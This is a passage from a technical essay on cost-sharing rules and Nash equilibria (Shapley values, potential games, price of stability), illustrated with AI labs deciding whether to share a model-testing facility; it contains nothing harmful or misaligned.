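### Which rules always leave an equilibrium

These examples rule out particular formulas, but three papers identified every formula that works. *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria* (Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant, 2010) characterized the cost-sharing rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in every network game where each link has a fixed cost. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe these rules as the generalized weighted Shapley values. The family includes priority rules, under which one user pays for the whole link and the others use it free. Jason Marden and Adam Wierman then proved a parallel result for players who divide revenue instead of cost.

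Both results concern the worst case. They show that only the Shapley family guarantees an equilibrium for one particular cost function, in which the cost is the same whoever the users are. But a designer normally knows the real costs. A testing facility has tiers, per-test costs and secrecy costs, and the two results left open whether some other rule might guarantee an equilibrium for that combination.

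Gopalakrishnan and colleagues closed this gap. They consider any fixed set of cost functions, each with a rule for dividing it, and all the games that can be built from them, with any number of resources and any lists of options for the players. They prove that every such game has a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if each rule is a generalized weighted Shapley value of the total it collects, with the same weights and priority classes for all the rules.

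A budget-balanced rule collects exactly the cost, so it must be a generalized weighted Shapley value of the cost itself. Without budget balance, the facility can choose any total for each set of members, but it must still divide that total by a Shapley formula. In the two-lab case, for example, the marginal-contribution rule charges A 10 when alone, B 6 when alone, and A 6 and B 2 when both are members. The total for both is 8, so a subsidy must cover the remaining 4 of the cost. These charges are the Shapley shares for a facility that costs 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for both.

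Every rule in the family produces a potential game, or the slight variation that priority classes require, so a rule can guarantee equilibria only by producing games of this kind. This was unexpected, because potential games are a small part of the games that have pure equilibria.

*Sharing Non-Anonymous Costs of Multiple Resources Optimally* (Klimm and Schmand, 2018) summarises the theorem as showing that the family is the unique maximal class of rules with the guarantee. It makes explicit a condition called uniformity, which requires each user to pay the same share at any two resources with the same cost function and the same users. It also notes that Shapley shares restore equilibria in weighted congestion games, where costs depend on the users' combined weight and a pure equilibrium may otherwise not exist.

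### How the proof eliminates the other rules

Hart and Mas-Colell's potential already showed that rules in the Shapley family guarantee an equilibrium. To prove that no other rule does, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had to find, for every other rule, a game without an equilibrium. They derived a series of necessary conditions, each from a game in which a rule that violates the condition makes the players cycle through their choices without settling.

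The proof first reduces the problem to budget-balanced rules. Labs respond to what they are charged, not to what the facility spends, so their behaviour stays the same if the facility's costs change but the charges don't. Any rule is budget-balanced with respect to the total it collects, so the proof can treat that total as the cost.

Under the next condition, a rule may charge only the labs that contribute to the cost. A lab contributes if adding it to at least one set of the other members changes that set's cost. A lab that does not contribute must pay nothing, and its presence must not change what the others pay.

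To see why, suppose that two labs cost nothing to serve, alone or together, but the rule makes one pay the other 1 when they share a facility. Each lab can choose between two identical facilities. Whenever they share one, the lab that pays moves to the other facility and the lab that receives the money follows, so they never settle. An equal split violates this condition when it charges a member whose presence never changes the cost.

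The proof then breaks the rule into parts, using the inclusion functions and coefficients introduced earlier. A safe rule must divide each coefficient separately among the labs in its set, with no negative fractions, and each lab's charge must be the sum of its shares. The revenue-based fee fails because it gives B a negative fraction. The coefficient for A and B together is −4, the saving from joint service. A pays 3 instead of 10, a reduction of 7, so its fraction of the saving is 7/4. B pays 9 instead of 6, an increase of 3, so its fraction is −3/4.

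An equal split fails even when there is no saving to divide. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which two players are worth 5 and 3 separately and 8 together. The pair's coefficient is zero, so the players must receive 5 and 3 respectively, but an equal split gives each of them 4.

The rule could still use different weights to divide each coefficient. Two consistency conditions prevent that. Global consistency requires any two labs to divide every coefficient that involves them both in the same ratio. Proportional division of the core in the three-lab example violates this. When only A and B share the core, they divide the saving in the ratio 1 to 4. When C also shares it, A's and B's fractions of the three-lab correction are 11/105 and 64/105, a ratio of about 1 to 5.8. The weighted Shapley value keeps the ratio at 1 to 4, which is the only reason it charges A 4.27 for the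 core instead of 4.0.

Cyclic consistency applies to three or more labs that share savings in pairs. If A and B split their saving equally, and B receives twice as much as C when B and C share, then A must receive twice as much as C when A and C share. One of the rules that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues test instead gives C twice as much as A, which leads to a three-way cycle.

Once the ratios agree, one can construct a single system of weights from them. A lab that receives nothing from a saving it shares with another goes into a lower priority class. If two labs never affect each other's costs, directly or through other labs, their relative weight is arbitrary because it never affects a charge. The same system must apply to every cost function in the set, so a facility with several tiers can't choose separate weights for each tier and keep the guarantee.

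### Private valuations as extra resources

This model can include what testing is worth to a lab, even though players gain or lose only through the resources they use. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues add these valuations by attaching an artificial resource to each option. In the first example, Lab A's option to join would consist of the facility and an artificial resource that gives A 5, and its option to stay out would contain one that gives A zero. No other lab can use these artificial resources, so the Shapley rule assigns their whole value to A.

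The artificial resources have their own potential, so adding them preserves the guarantee for Shapley rules. Adding them can't give the guarantee to a rule that lacks it, because if some game with valuations has no equilibrium under a rule, some game without valuations has none either. For example, suppose the two labs in the cycle have two identical facilities and each must use one, whatever it costs. Under the revenue-based fee, A pays 3 if it is with B and 10 if it is alone, so it follows B. B pays 9 with A and 6 alone, so it moves to the other facility. There is still no equilibrium, even though the labs' limits no longer matter.

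### One facility and a choice to join or stay out

The theorem requires an equilibrium in every game that the cost functions allow. A single facility with a fixed list of potential members allows far fewer games, and with three or more labs, some rules outside the Shapley family still guarantee an equilibrium in all of them.

The most useful group is the cross-monotonic rules, under which no member's payment rises when another lab joins. A new member therefore never makes joining less attractive to the other labs. Economists call a game with this property supermodular, and Donald Topkis proved in 1979 that such games have pure equilibria.

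With one facility, a short argument shows that an equilibrium exists. Every lab starts as a member, and a lab leaves if its charge is above its limit. Each departure can only raise the charges of the remaining labs, so a lab that returned would face a charge at least as high as the one that made it leave. No lab therefore leaves twice, and the process ends after at most as many steps as there are labs. At that point, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

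This argument does not need a potential. It applies, for example, to the egalitarian rule that Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray proposed in 1989, as long as the cost is submodular, meaning that a lab adds no more cost to a larger set of members than to a smaller set contained in it. The rule finds the group with the lowest average cost, charges each of its members that average, and repeats the procedure with the remaining labs and the remaining cost. For the three-tier facility it gives these charges:

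| Members | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab alone | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | – |
| A and C | 12 | – | 18 |
| B and C | – | 15 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No lab's charge rises when another joins, so every set of limits leaves a stable membership. But the rule is not a generalized weighted Shapley value, because it violates cyclic consistency. A and B divide their saving of 12 in the ratio 2 to 10, and B and C divide theirs of 20 in the ratio 5 to 15. Cyclic consistency would require A to receive a sixteenth of the saving of 12 that it shares with C, but A receives none.

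The egalitarian rule is stable, but that alone does not make it a good rule. With the limits used earlier (7 for A, 9 for B and 32 for C), A and B leave because the egalitarian charge of 10 exceeds their limits, and C pays the full 30 alone. Under the Shapley value, all three labs can be members for the same total of 30.

Under a cross-monotonic rule, no lab's charge rises when another joins. Secrecy costs can also make such a rule impossible if it must be budget-balanced. In the first example, basic equipment and staff cost 12 and each pair of members added 1. Leaving aside tests and special tiers, which don't affect the comparison, five labs would cost 22, or 4.4 each, and six would cost 27, or 4.5 each. A cross-monotonic rule would not allow this rise in the average charge, so no budget-balanced rule for this facility can be cross-monotonic once six labs may join. The Shapley value still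 guarantees an equilibrium, because the potential argument works whether charges rise or fall. A facility with few members and low secrecy costs can therefore choose from a wider range of rules than one that expects to grow.

### Several facilities and bundles of tests

The theorem matters more in practice when labs can choose among several providers or combine tests from different ones. Suppose two providers each offer a cyber tier for 4 and a biology tier for 8, and every lab needs one cyber tier and one biology tier. Lab A wants both tiers from the same provider, to avoid connecting its systems twice. Lab B insists on using both providers, to avoid depending on a single one. Whichever providers they choose for each tier, the labs share exactly one tier.

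If A and B share a cyber tier, A pays 1 of the 4 and B pays 3. If they share a biology tier, A pays 6 of the 8 and B pays 2. Both splits are weighted Shapley values, but A has three times B's weight for the cyber tier and a third of B's weight for the biology tier. Sharing a cyber tier makes A's total bill 9 and B's 11, while sharing a biology tier makes them 10 and 6. A therefore keeps switching provider to share a cyber tier, and B keeps swapping its two providers to share a biology tier. Using the same weights for both tiers would remove the conflict.

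The egalitarian rule can leave no equilibrium in a similar arrangement. Suppose A and B buy several rounds of testing at facilities with the three-tier costs above, and each round is billed separately. Their options ensure that they always share one block of rounds, either two rounds without C or three rounds with C, and use the other kind of block without each other. Over all five rounds, A pays 56 if they share the shorter block and 54 if they share the longer one, while B pays 65 and 70 respectively. The labs again prefer to share different blocks, and either can always bring about the outcome it prefers. With Shapley charges, each would save 6 by sharing the shorter block instead of the longer one.

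These arrangements are contrived, and the theorem does not establish how often real options would resemble them. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that the result depends on allowing every list of options. In a coverage game they cite, players can select only one resource at a time, and a rule outside the family still guarantees an equilibrium. It is an open problem which restrictions on the options let other rules guarantee an equilibrium.

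A designer who knows the options and the alternatives in advance has more freedom. *A Characterization of Undirected Graphs Admitting Optimal Cost Shares* (Harks, Huber and Surek, 2017) studies rules written for one known network, where each link may have its own formula. The designer picks a target outcome and sets the charges for it. A player who moves to a link outside its part of the target may have to pay that link's whole cost. The target is then an equilibrium if the charges cover the cost of every link and no player would save by moving to new links and paying their full cost. Such charges do not always exist. In one of the paper's two-player examples, the cheapest network costs 22, but the designer can collect at most 9 from one player and 12 from the other.

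In the two-lab example, a designer who knew that the limits were 5 for A and 7 for B could charge those amounts and keep both labs in. A's charge of 5 is below the range that any generalized weighted Shapley value allows, so the rule works only because it fits these limits. If the limits turned out to be 6 for A and 6.5 for B, B would join alone for 6, and A would then join for 5. B would then leave rather than pay 7, and A would leave rather than pay 10 alone.

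## Equilibria in which nobody joins

The Shapley value guarantees a stable membership, but that membership may be empty. The three-tier facility described earlier costs 12 to serve Lab A alone, 20 for Lab B, 30 for Lab C and 30 for all three. Suppose testing is worth 5 to A, 9 to B and 20 to C, and none of them can get it more cheaply elsewhere. If all three join, they pay 4, 8 and 18, so A and B each gain 1, C gains 2, and no lab wants to leave. But if the facility has no members, the first lab to join must pay the full cost of serving it, which is 12 for A, 20 for B or 30 for C. No lab wants to join on those terms because each would pay more than testing is worth to it.

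Both outcomes are pure Nash equilibria, although the labs are better off by 4 in total when all of them join.

| Members | Total value | Total cost | Total gain | Potential of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 12 | −7 | −7 |
| B | 9 | 20 | −11 | −11 |
| C | 20 | 30 | −10 | −10 |
| A and B | 14 | 20 | −6 | −12 |
| A and C | 25 | 30 | −5 | −11 |
| B and C | 29 | 30 | −1 | −11 |
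| A, B and C | 34 | 30 | 4 | −10 |

No budget-balanced rule can remove the empty equilibrium when no lab would pay for a facility of its own, because a sole member pays the whole cost of serving it. This is likely to be common, since a lab that already has computers and testers can often test in-house for less. In the first example, the labs' in-house costs were 15, 15 and 8, while a facility serving only one of them would have cost 20, 20 or 14. Under the Shapley value, all three would stay once they had joined, and together they would save 11 a year, but none would join first.

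### Which equilibrium the labs would reach

If labs only make changes that benefit them, they stay at whichever equilibrium they start from. Predicting more than that requires a model in which labs sometimes make mistakes. The standard one is log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993. In each round, one lab chosen at random reviews its decision while the others keep theirs. It picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β times its payoff from that option. The lab is equally likely to pick either option when β is zero, and almost always picks the better one when β is large.

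In the long run, each possible set of members occurs with a frequency proportional to e^(β × its potential) (recounted in Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024, *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*). As β grows, the labs therefore spend nearly all their time at the set with the highest potential. This is the empty set, with a potential of 0, compared with −10 when every lab joins.

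Suppose β is 0.5 per million dollars, which gives a lab a 27% chance of making a choice that costs it $2 million. The facility is empty about 94% of the time and full less than 1% of the time. To fill an empty facility, the first lab must join at a loss, and the second can at best break even. For example, A could join and lose $7 million, then C could join and lose $4 million, and only then would B gain by joining. A full facility can empty after one mistake that costs a lab $1 million. If A leaves, B's share rises to $10 million and B has a reason to leave too, after which C would have to pay for everything. In any one round, there is a 34% chance that some lab leaves the full facility and a 1.3% chance that some lab joins the empty one.

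The prediction does not depend on every detail of the model. Marden and Shamma (2012) found slight variants of log-linear learning that still favour the highest potential under looser assumptions, and Maddux and colleagues showed that their guarantee still holds when players observe payoffs with small errors. But the prediction is about the long run, which may take a long time to reach. If β is 5, A and B would each leave the full facility by mistake in fewer than 1% of their reviews, and the first departure would take more than 200 reviews on average. For labs this careful, the starting point matters much more than the potential. Real labs can also talk to one another, which the model rules out, and a contract that binds only when enough labs sign would let them fill an empty facility in one step.

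### Why the potential and the total gain differ

The potential measures each lab's own incentive to join, but not what a new member saves the others. If the labs join in the order A, B, C, their entry payments again add up to 44. When B joins, A's bill falls by 6. When C joins, A's bill falls by another 2 and B's falls by 6. These reductions total 14, which is the difference between the potential of the cost, 44, and the actual cost, 30. It is also the difference between the total gain of 4 and the game's potential of −10.

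Klimm and Schmand give a formula that shows the same thing in another way. The potential of the cost is a weighted sum of the cost of every group that the members could form. If there are *s* members, a group of *t* labs has the weight

(*s* − *t*)! (*t* − 1)! / *s*!

With three members, the weight is 1/3 for each single lab, 1/6 for each pair and 1/3 for the full group. The potential is therefore (12 + 20 + 30)/3 + (20 + 30 + 30)/6 + 30/3 = 44. Most of this total comes from facilities for one or two labs, which the three members don't need.

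Full membership is worthwhile here if testing is worth more than 30 to the labs in total, but it has a higher potential than the empty facility only if that value is more than 44. Between those two figures, log-linear learning favours the empty facility, even though the labs would be better off if they all joined. The same gap exists in the first example, where the labs' in-house costs total 38 and the shared facility costs 27. The potential of the cost is 38.5, so the empty facility has the higher potential by half a million dollars, even though sharing would save 11 million.

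Researchers who study log-linear learning often call the outcome with the highest potential the "efficient" equilibrium. Maddux and colleagues do too, and say the term fits when the potential rises and falls with total welfare. It does under the marginal-contribution rule, so the learning process would favour full membership, but the labs' payments would not cover the facility's cost.

Weighting the labs' cost shares makes the outcome harder to predict, because a change in a lab's payoff no longer equals the change in the potential. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, showed that logit-response learning can then fail to select the outcome with the highest potential.

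### A facility that loses its members one at a time

In the examples so far, full membership is stable once the labs reach it, but in the next one it is not. Five labs must have their models tested, and a facility that can serve any number of them costs 61. Testing in-house would cost Lab A 60, B 30, C 20, D 15 and E 12. The facility has a single fixed cost, so the Shapley value splits it equally.

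| Members | Share of each | Who leaves | Its in-house cost | Total spending of all five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 12.2 | E | 12 | 61 |
| A, B, C, D | 15.25 | D | 15 | 73 |
| A, B, C | 20.33 | C | 20 | 88 |
| A, B | 30.5 | B | 30 | 108 |
| A | 61 | A | 60 | 138 |
| None | – | – | – | 137 |

The labs end up spending 137 on testing that they could have had for 61. Each departing lab saves between 0.2 and 1. These savings add up to less than 2.3, while total spending rises by 76.

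The only equilibrium is the one in which nobody joins. It is stable because a lab that joined alone would pay 61, more than even A spends in-house. No group of members is stable. The in-house costs are 60 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so in any group of *k* labs, at least one has an in-house cost of 60/*k* or less. As a member, that lab would pay 61/*k*, so it would do better by leaving.

This conclusion holds whether the labs move one at a time, in any order, or all at once. Lab E would pay at least 12.2 whatever the others do, so it stays out. Knowing that E will stay out, D would pay at least 15.25, so it stays out too, and the same reasoning applies to C, B and A. A contract that binds only when enough labs sign would not help either, because however many sign, one of them would rather test in-house.

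The collapse depends on the exact figures. If the facility cost 59 instead of 61, the members would pay 59/*k* each, and every comparison in the table would reverse. Lab A would join an empty facility for 59, B would then join for 29.5, and the others would follow. Full membership would be the only equilibrium. A grant of 2 a year would therefore save the labs and the donor 76 in total.

### The price of stability

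Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the original version of this example in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. There, players connect to a network, and the users of each link split its cost equally. The players' private paths cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and all the players can share a path that costs slightly more than 1. The paper uses the example to study the price of stability, the total cost in the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the five labs, this ratio is 137/61, or about 2.25.

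Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the ratio can never be much worse than this. With *n* players it is at most the harmonic number

*H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

*H*(*n*) is about 1.8 for three labs, 2.3 for five and 2.9 for ten. If *k* labs share a fixed cost equally, its potential is the cost times *H*(*k*). The proof starts from the cheapest arrangement and lets labs make changes that benefit them until none is left. The potential of the total cost starts at no more than *H*(*n*) times the lowest possible cost, and every change lowers it. The actual cost is never above the potential, so the equilibrium they reach costs at most *H*(*n*) times the minimum. For the five labs, the potential starts at 139.3 and ends at 137.

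The bound also holds if labs choose any combination of tiers from several facilities, if a facility can take only a limited number of members, or if its cost rises with membership at a slowing rate.

Suppose that testing in-house would cost each of the five labs 60. Full membership is then an equilibrium with a total cost of 61, but so is the empty facility, with a total cost of 300. In general, the worst equilibrium can cost up to *n* times the minimum when costs are fixed. Log-linear learning favours the equilibria where the potential of the cost is lowest. *An H(n/2) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability of Undirected Network Design Games* (2014) describes a measure from Kawase and Makino that considers only these equilibria. The harmonic bound applies to all of them, because their potential cannot exceed that of the cheapest arrangement. In the example, the potential is 139.3 for full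 membership and 300 for the empty facility, so log-linear learning favours full membership.

Secrecy costs weaken the bound. Klimm and Schmand proved that *H*(*n*) remains the correct bound for every submodular cost, but the ratio can reach *n* if each new member adds more cost than the last. For costs that mix the two patterns, they give an upper bound of *n* times *H*(*n*), which is about 11 for five labs.

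A testing facility should do better than that figure. If its costs consist of tiers, tests and a fixed secrecy cost for each pair of members, the potential includes half of every secrecy cost and at least the full amount of every other cost. The actual cost is therefore at most twice the potential, and the argument above gives a bound of 2 × *H*(*n*), or about 4.6 for five labs. A facility can also become too large, because a joining lab pays only half of the secrecy costs it adds. A lab that joins four others at a secrecy cost of 1 per pair adds 4 to the bill but pays only 2, so it may join even when its membership costs the group more than it saves.

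### Choosing weights that keep every lab in

Equal shares fail in the five-lab example because they don't reflect how much more A would spend in-house than E. If the labs paid in proportion to their in-house costs, their shares would be about 26.7, 13.4, 8.9, 6.7 and 5.3. Each would pay about 45% of what it would spend alone, and none would leave.

A rule from the Shapley family can produce these shares. A division of the cost is in the core if no group of labs pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Serving any group here costs 61, so every split of 61 into non-negative payments is in the core. Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1992 that every division in the core is a generalized weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights and priority classes.

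Finding the weights takes some work, because the weighted Shapley value doesn't divide a fixed cost in proportion to weight. With the formula that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give, a lab's share of this facility is

61 × its weight × sum over all groups that include it of [ ±1 / total weight of the group ]

The sign is plus for groups with an odd number of labs and minus for the rest. As before, a higher weight lowers a lab's share.

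| Lab | In-house cost | Equal share | Share with weights 1, 1.7, 2.2, 2.6, 3 | Share with weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12.2 | 27.1 | 32.7 |
| B | 30 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| C | 20 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| D | 15 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| E | 12 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The weights in the fourth column nearly reproduce the proportional shares. A's in-house cost is five times E's, but E needs only three times A's weight. The simpler weights in the last column also keep all five labs in, so the facility doesn't need exact weights.

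The method works for any single facility with a submodular cost. If serving all the labs together is the cheapest arrangement, a result of Jack Edmonds on submodular functions implies that some division in the core charges no lab more than its limit. The theorem of Monderer, Samet and Shapley then supplies weights that produce this division. For example, when labs A, B and C had limits of 7, 7 and 32 at the three-tier facility, B stayed out because its Shapley share was 8. Doubling B's weight lowers its share to about 4.7, while A pays 5 and C pays 20.3. All three labs then join, and the facility still covers its cost.

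Weights make the empty equilibrium easier to escape but do not remove it, because Lab A would still have to pay 61 if it joined alone. With the weights in the fourth column, only A and B need to join together. They would pay 38.4 and 22.6, both below their in-house costs, and C, D and E would each then gain by joining. Under equal shares, B would pay 30.5 and leave.

### What the facility must know

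To choose such weights, the facility has to know the labs' in-house costs. Each lab has a reason to understate its own, since labs with the cheapest alternatives pay least. The facility might need some form of bidding for membership to get accurate figures.

Small errors may do little harm. If A's in-house cost turned out to be 25 instead of 60, A would leave under the weights in the fourth column, but the other four would stay and pay 22.5, 16.0, 12.5 and 10.0. Large errors can bring back the full collapse. If the in-house costs were in the reverse order, so that A's was 12 and E's was 60, A would leave first because it would pay 27.1. B would then leave because its share of 22.5 would exceed its in-house cost of 15, followed by C (24.4 against 20), D (32.7 against 30) and E (61 against 60).

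This can happen under any fixed choice of weights. When all five labs are members, at least one pays 12.2 or more, and its in-house cost may be only 12. If it leaves, at least one of the other four pays 15.25 or more, and its in-house cost may be only 15. The departures can continue until the last lab leaves. With a fixed cost, no weighted Shapley share falls when another member leaves, so a lab that drops out has no reason to return. Klimm and Schmand conclude that when costs are submodular, no uniform rule (one based only on a facility's cost and its users) has a better worst case than the Shapley value.

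The best equilibrium can be much worse under some weighted rules. If players split the cost of each link in proportion to their weights, even the best equilibrium can cost a multiple of the minimum that grows linearly with the number of players. Anshelevich and colleagues showed this using weights that increase exponentially.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that the Shapley rule is optimal in directed networks, where links run one way. In undirected networks, simple priority rules are essentially optimal, but that result is of little use to the five labs because a priority rule charges the whole cost to one member, and none of the labs will pay 61. The undirected model also lets a player reach its destination over another player's private link, which would be like one lab using a rival's in-house testing team.

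### Rules designed for known alternatives

A designer who does know the alternatives can avoid the harmonic bound. *Efficient Black-Box Reductions for Separable Cost Sharing* (Harks, Hoefer and colleagues, 2018) studies rules written for one known set of players and options. Its main examples are facility location games, in which each player picks a facility, pays a share of its cost, and bears a private cost of using it, such as travel. For a lab, the private cost could be the work of connecting its systems to the facility.

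A rule can make a planned arrangement stable in these games if two conditions hold. Each member's private cost must be no more than the cost of its cheapest alternative, and the members must be able to cover the facility's cost without any member's share and private cost together exceeding the cost of that alternative. If connecting to the facility costs each of the five labs 3, they could pay shares of up to 57, 27, 17, 12 and 9, or 122 in total. That is twice the facility's cost of 61, so a rule can make full membership stable.

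The cheapest arrangement always meets these conditions in a facility location game, so the price of stability is 1. Computing that arrangement is hard when there are many players and facilities. Harks and colleagues give a fast method with a bound of 1.488 for private costs that behave like distances. With five or ten labs, a computer can check every arrangement, so the difficulty hardly matters here. The stability result does not extend to general networks with private costs, where even two players may have a cheapest arrangement that no such rule can make stable.

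A facility might know its potential members but not which of them will want testing in a given year. *Designing Networks with Good Equilibria under Uncertainty* (Christodoulou and Sgouritsa, 2015) studies this problem for players who must all connect to one point of an undirected network. The designer knows the network and fixes the cost-sharing rule in advance, aiming for a low total cost in even the worst equilibrium, whichever players appear. In some networks the designer can keep the cost within a constant factor of the minimum, but in others the factor grows with the logarithm of the number of players, so knowing the network doesn't help. If the designer also knows how likely each player is to take part, a constant factor is always possible.

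Their rules mostly rank the players and charge each link to the highest-ranked player who uses it. In one small example, though, both equal sharing and every ranking can lead to a cost of 5 when the minimum is 4. Dividing the players into two priority classes, with equal sharing inside each class, always gives the minimum.

*Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* (Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) allows the designer to charge more than a link costs to steer players away from poor outcomes. If all players have the same options and costs rise at a slowing rate, the paper's Never-Walk-Alone protocol keeps the total cost of even the worst equilibrium within a factor of just over 2 of the minimum, or just over 1 when there are at least two players. But labs with different in-house costs do not have the same options. For players who start from different points, the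 paper proves that the factor can grow in proportion to the number of players, or to the square root of that number if the designer may overcharge.

Overcharging would not get labs to join an empty facility, because the first lab to join already faces too high a bill. That lab would change its decision only if the charge were lower or it had a promise that others would join too.

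## Benefits that depend on what rivals do

In the examples so far, each lab's limit stayed the same whichever rivals joined, and the proof that an equilibrium exists relied on this. Competing developers may not have fixed limits, because a certificate can be worth more or less to a lab when its rivals lack one. A lab may also free-ride, benefiting from a facility that only its rivals pay for. Rivalry can leave no equilibrium, even under the Shapley value. With free-riding, an equilibrium usually exists, but nobody pays in it.

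### A leader and a follower

Suppose the facility gives each member a certificate that its models have passed the tests. The facility costs $8 million a year whether one lab joins or two, so each lab's Shapley share is $4 million a year if both join.

The leading lab values the certificate at 9 if no other lab has one, because it can advertise the difference, and at 3 if a smaller follower also has one. The follower values the certificate at only 2 if the leader doesn't have one, because few customers ask for a certificate that the leader lacks. If both labs have one, it is worth 6 to the follower, because customers start to expect it. A lab that stays out gains nothing and pays nothing.

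| Members | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | The leader joins, because it would gain 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Leader | 1 | 0 | The follower joins, because it would gain 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Both | −1 | 2 | The leader leaves, because it is paying 4 for something worth 3 |
| Follower | 0 | −6 | The follower leaves, because it is paying 8 for something worth 2 |

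The facility is then empty and the leader has the same reason to join as before, so the labs keep joining and leaving indefinitely. The revenue-based fee also produced a cycle, but the cost-sharing rule caused that one. This cycle occurs even though the labs share costs by the Shapley value.

### The four-cycle test

Monderer and Shapley found a way to tell whether a game has a potential without constructing one. Suppose labs *i* and *j* both start out of the facility and every other lab's choice stays fixed. Lab *i* joins, then *j* joins, then *i* leaves, then *j* leaves. The labs are back where they started, so any potential must have returned to its original value. Each step changes the potential by the same amount as the moving lab's payoff, so the four payoff changes must sum to zero. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, restates their theorem that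 the converse also holds, so a game has a potential if the sum is zero for every such cycle.

When labs can only join or stay out, the condition is easier to read in another form. Write *g*ᵢ(*j* in) for what lab *i* gains by joining when *j* is a member, and *g*ᵢ(*j* out) for what it gains when *j* is not. The test requires

*g*ᵢ(*j* in) − *g*ᵢ(*j* out) = *g*ⱼ(*i* in) − *g*ⱼ(*i* out)

In words, lab *j*'s membership must change lab *i*'s gain from joining by exactly as much as *i*'s membership changes *j*'s gain. This must hold for every pair of labs and every combination of the other labs' choices about whether to join, which requires 1 comparison for two labs, 6 for three labs and 240 for six labs.

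Under Shapley cost sharing, any two labs' participation always changes each other's charges by the same amount. At the three-tier facility, Lab A and Lab B each lowered the other's charge by 6. The revenue-based fee failed this test because it lowered one lab's charge and raised the other's.

For the leader and the follower, the test can be applied to costs and benefits separately.

| Effect of the other lab's membership on the gain from joining | Leader | Follower |
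|---|---|---|
| Through the charge (8 falls to 4) | +4 | +4 |
| Through the value of the certificate | −6 | +4 |
| Total | −2 | +8 |

The cost part passes, but the benefit part fails. The totals differ by 10, which equals the sum of the labs' gains around the cycle (1 + 2 + 1 + 6).

A game that fails the test may still have an equilibrium. Two labs keep switching between joining and leaving only when one wants to make the same choice as the other, while the other wants to make the opposite choice. They settle if both prefer to join together or both prefer to join alone.

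With three labs, there may be no stable membership even if each lab would prefer to be the only member. Suppose each lab pays 3 for its own tests and there are no shared costs. Customers compare A's models mainly with B's, B's with C's, and C's with A's. A certificate is worth 5 to a lab if the rival in that comparison lacks one, and 1 otherwise. If A is in, C stays out, so B joins and A leaves. If A is out, C joins, so B stays out and A joins. A's choice is reversed in both cases, so no membership is stable.

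As Sandholm explains, a game has a potential exactly when each player's payoff is the sum of a function common to all players and a term that depends only on what the others do. A loss from rivalry that a lab suffers whether or not it joins belongs in the second term, so it does not affect the lab's decision. Suppose the follower's certificate costs the leader 6 in lost sales even if the leader has none. The leader's own certificate then adds 9 to its revenue whether or not the follower has one. Both labs join and stay, although the follower's +4 still makes the game fail the test. The leader ends up with −1, worse than if the facility had never opened, but leaving would give it −6.

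Different weights could also stop the original cycle. A weighted Shapley value can charge the leader 2.5 and the follower 5.5, and each would then gain 0.5 and stay. But the facility would have to know the certificate's value to each lab before choosing the weights, because under any fixed weights the labs would cycle for some set of values.

### Sharing value instead of cost

*A Shapley value representation of potential games* (Ui, 2000) suggests a more general fix. It proves that a game has a potential if and only if its payoffs are the Shapley values of a family of cooperative games, one for each combination of the players' choices. A cooperative game here lists what each group of players is worth, as a cost function lists what each group costs.

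In Sandholm's version of the theorem, the condition is that each group of players has a term that depends only on its members' choices, and a player's payoff is the sum of the terms for the groups it belongs to. Every member of a group therefore receives the same amount from that group's term. Shapley cost shares have this form because the rule splits each coefficient of the cost function equally. The value of the certificates does not have this form, because the interaction between the two labs is worth −6 to one and +4 to the other.

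The labs could restore the potential by sharing all benefits and costs that depend on who joins. They would use the Shapley value to divide the total value of the certificates minus the bill, instead of just the bill of 8.

| Members | Total value | Cost | Total gain | Leader receives | Follower receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Follower | 2 | 8 | −6 | – | −6 |
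| Both | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Separately, the two labs would gain 1 and −6, a total of −5. Together they gain 1, so joining together adds 6, of which each lab receives 3. The game now passes the test, since each lab's gain from joining rises by 3 when the other is a member.

It also has an equilibrium, in which the leader is the only member. For the leader to receive 4 when both join, the follower would have to pay the whole bill of 8, plus 1 to the leader for the loss of its exclusive certificate. The follower would pay 9 for membership worth 6, so it stays out. The labs' total gain is 1 whether or not the follower joins, but when it stays out, its models go untested.

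This method can keep the follower out even when the labs would do better together. The follower joins only if the total gain with both labs in is more than 7, but the labs benefit as a group if it is more than 1. This happens because the Shapley value includes what the follower would gain or lose as the sole member, even though the leader is already a member. The earlier examples where the potential favoured an empty facility have the same cause.

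*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) proves the corresponding result for players who choose among several teams and divide each team's profit in this way. Such games have an exact potential, and with *n* players the best possible total profit is at most 2 − 1/*n* times the total in the worst equilibrium. The bound assumes that a new member adds less profit to a larger team than to a smaller one. A testing facility with a large fixed cost does not fit this assumption, because its first member may bring a loss and its third a large gain.

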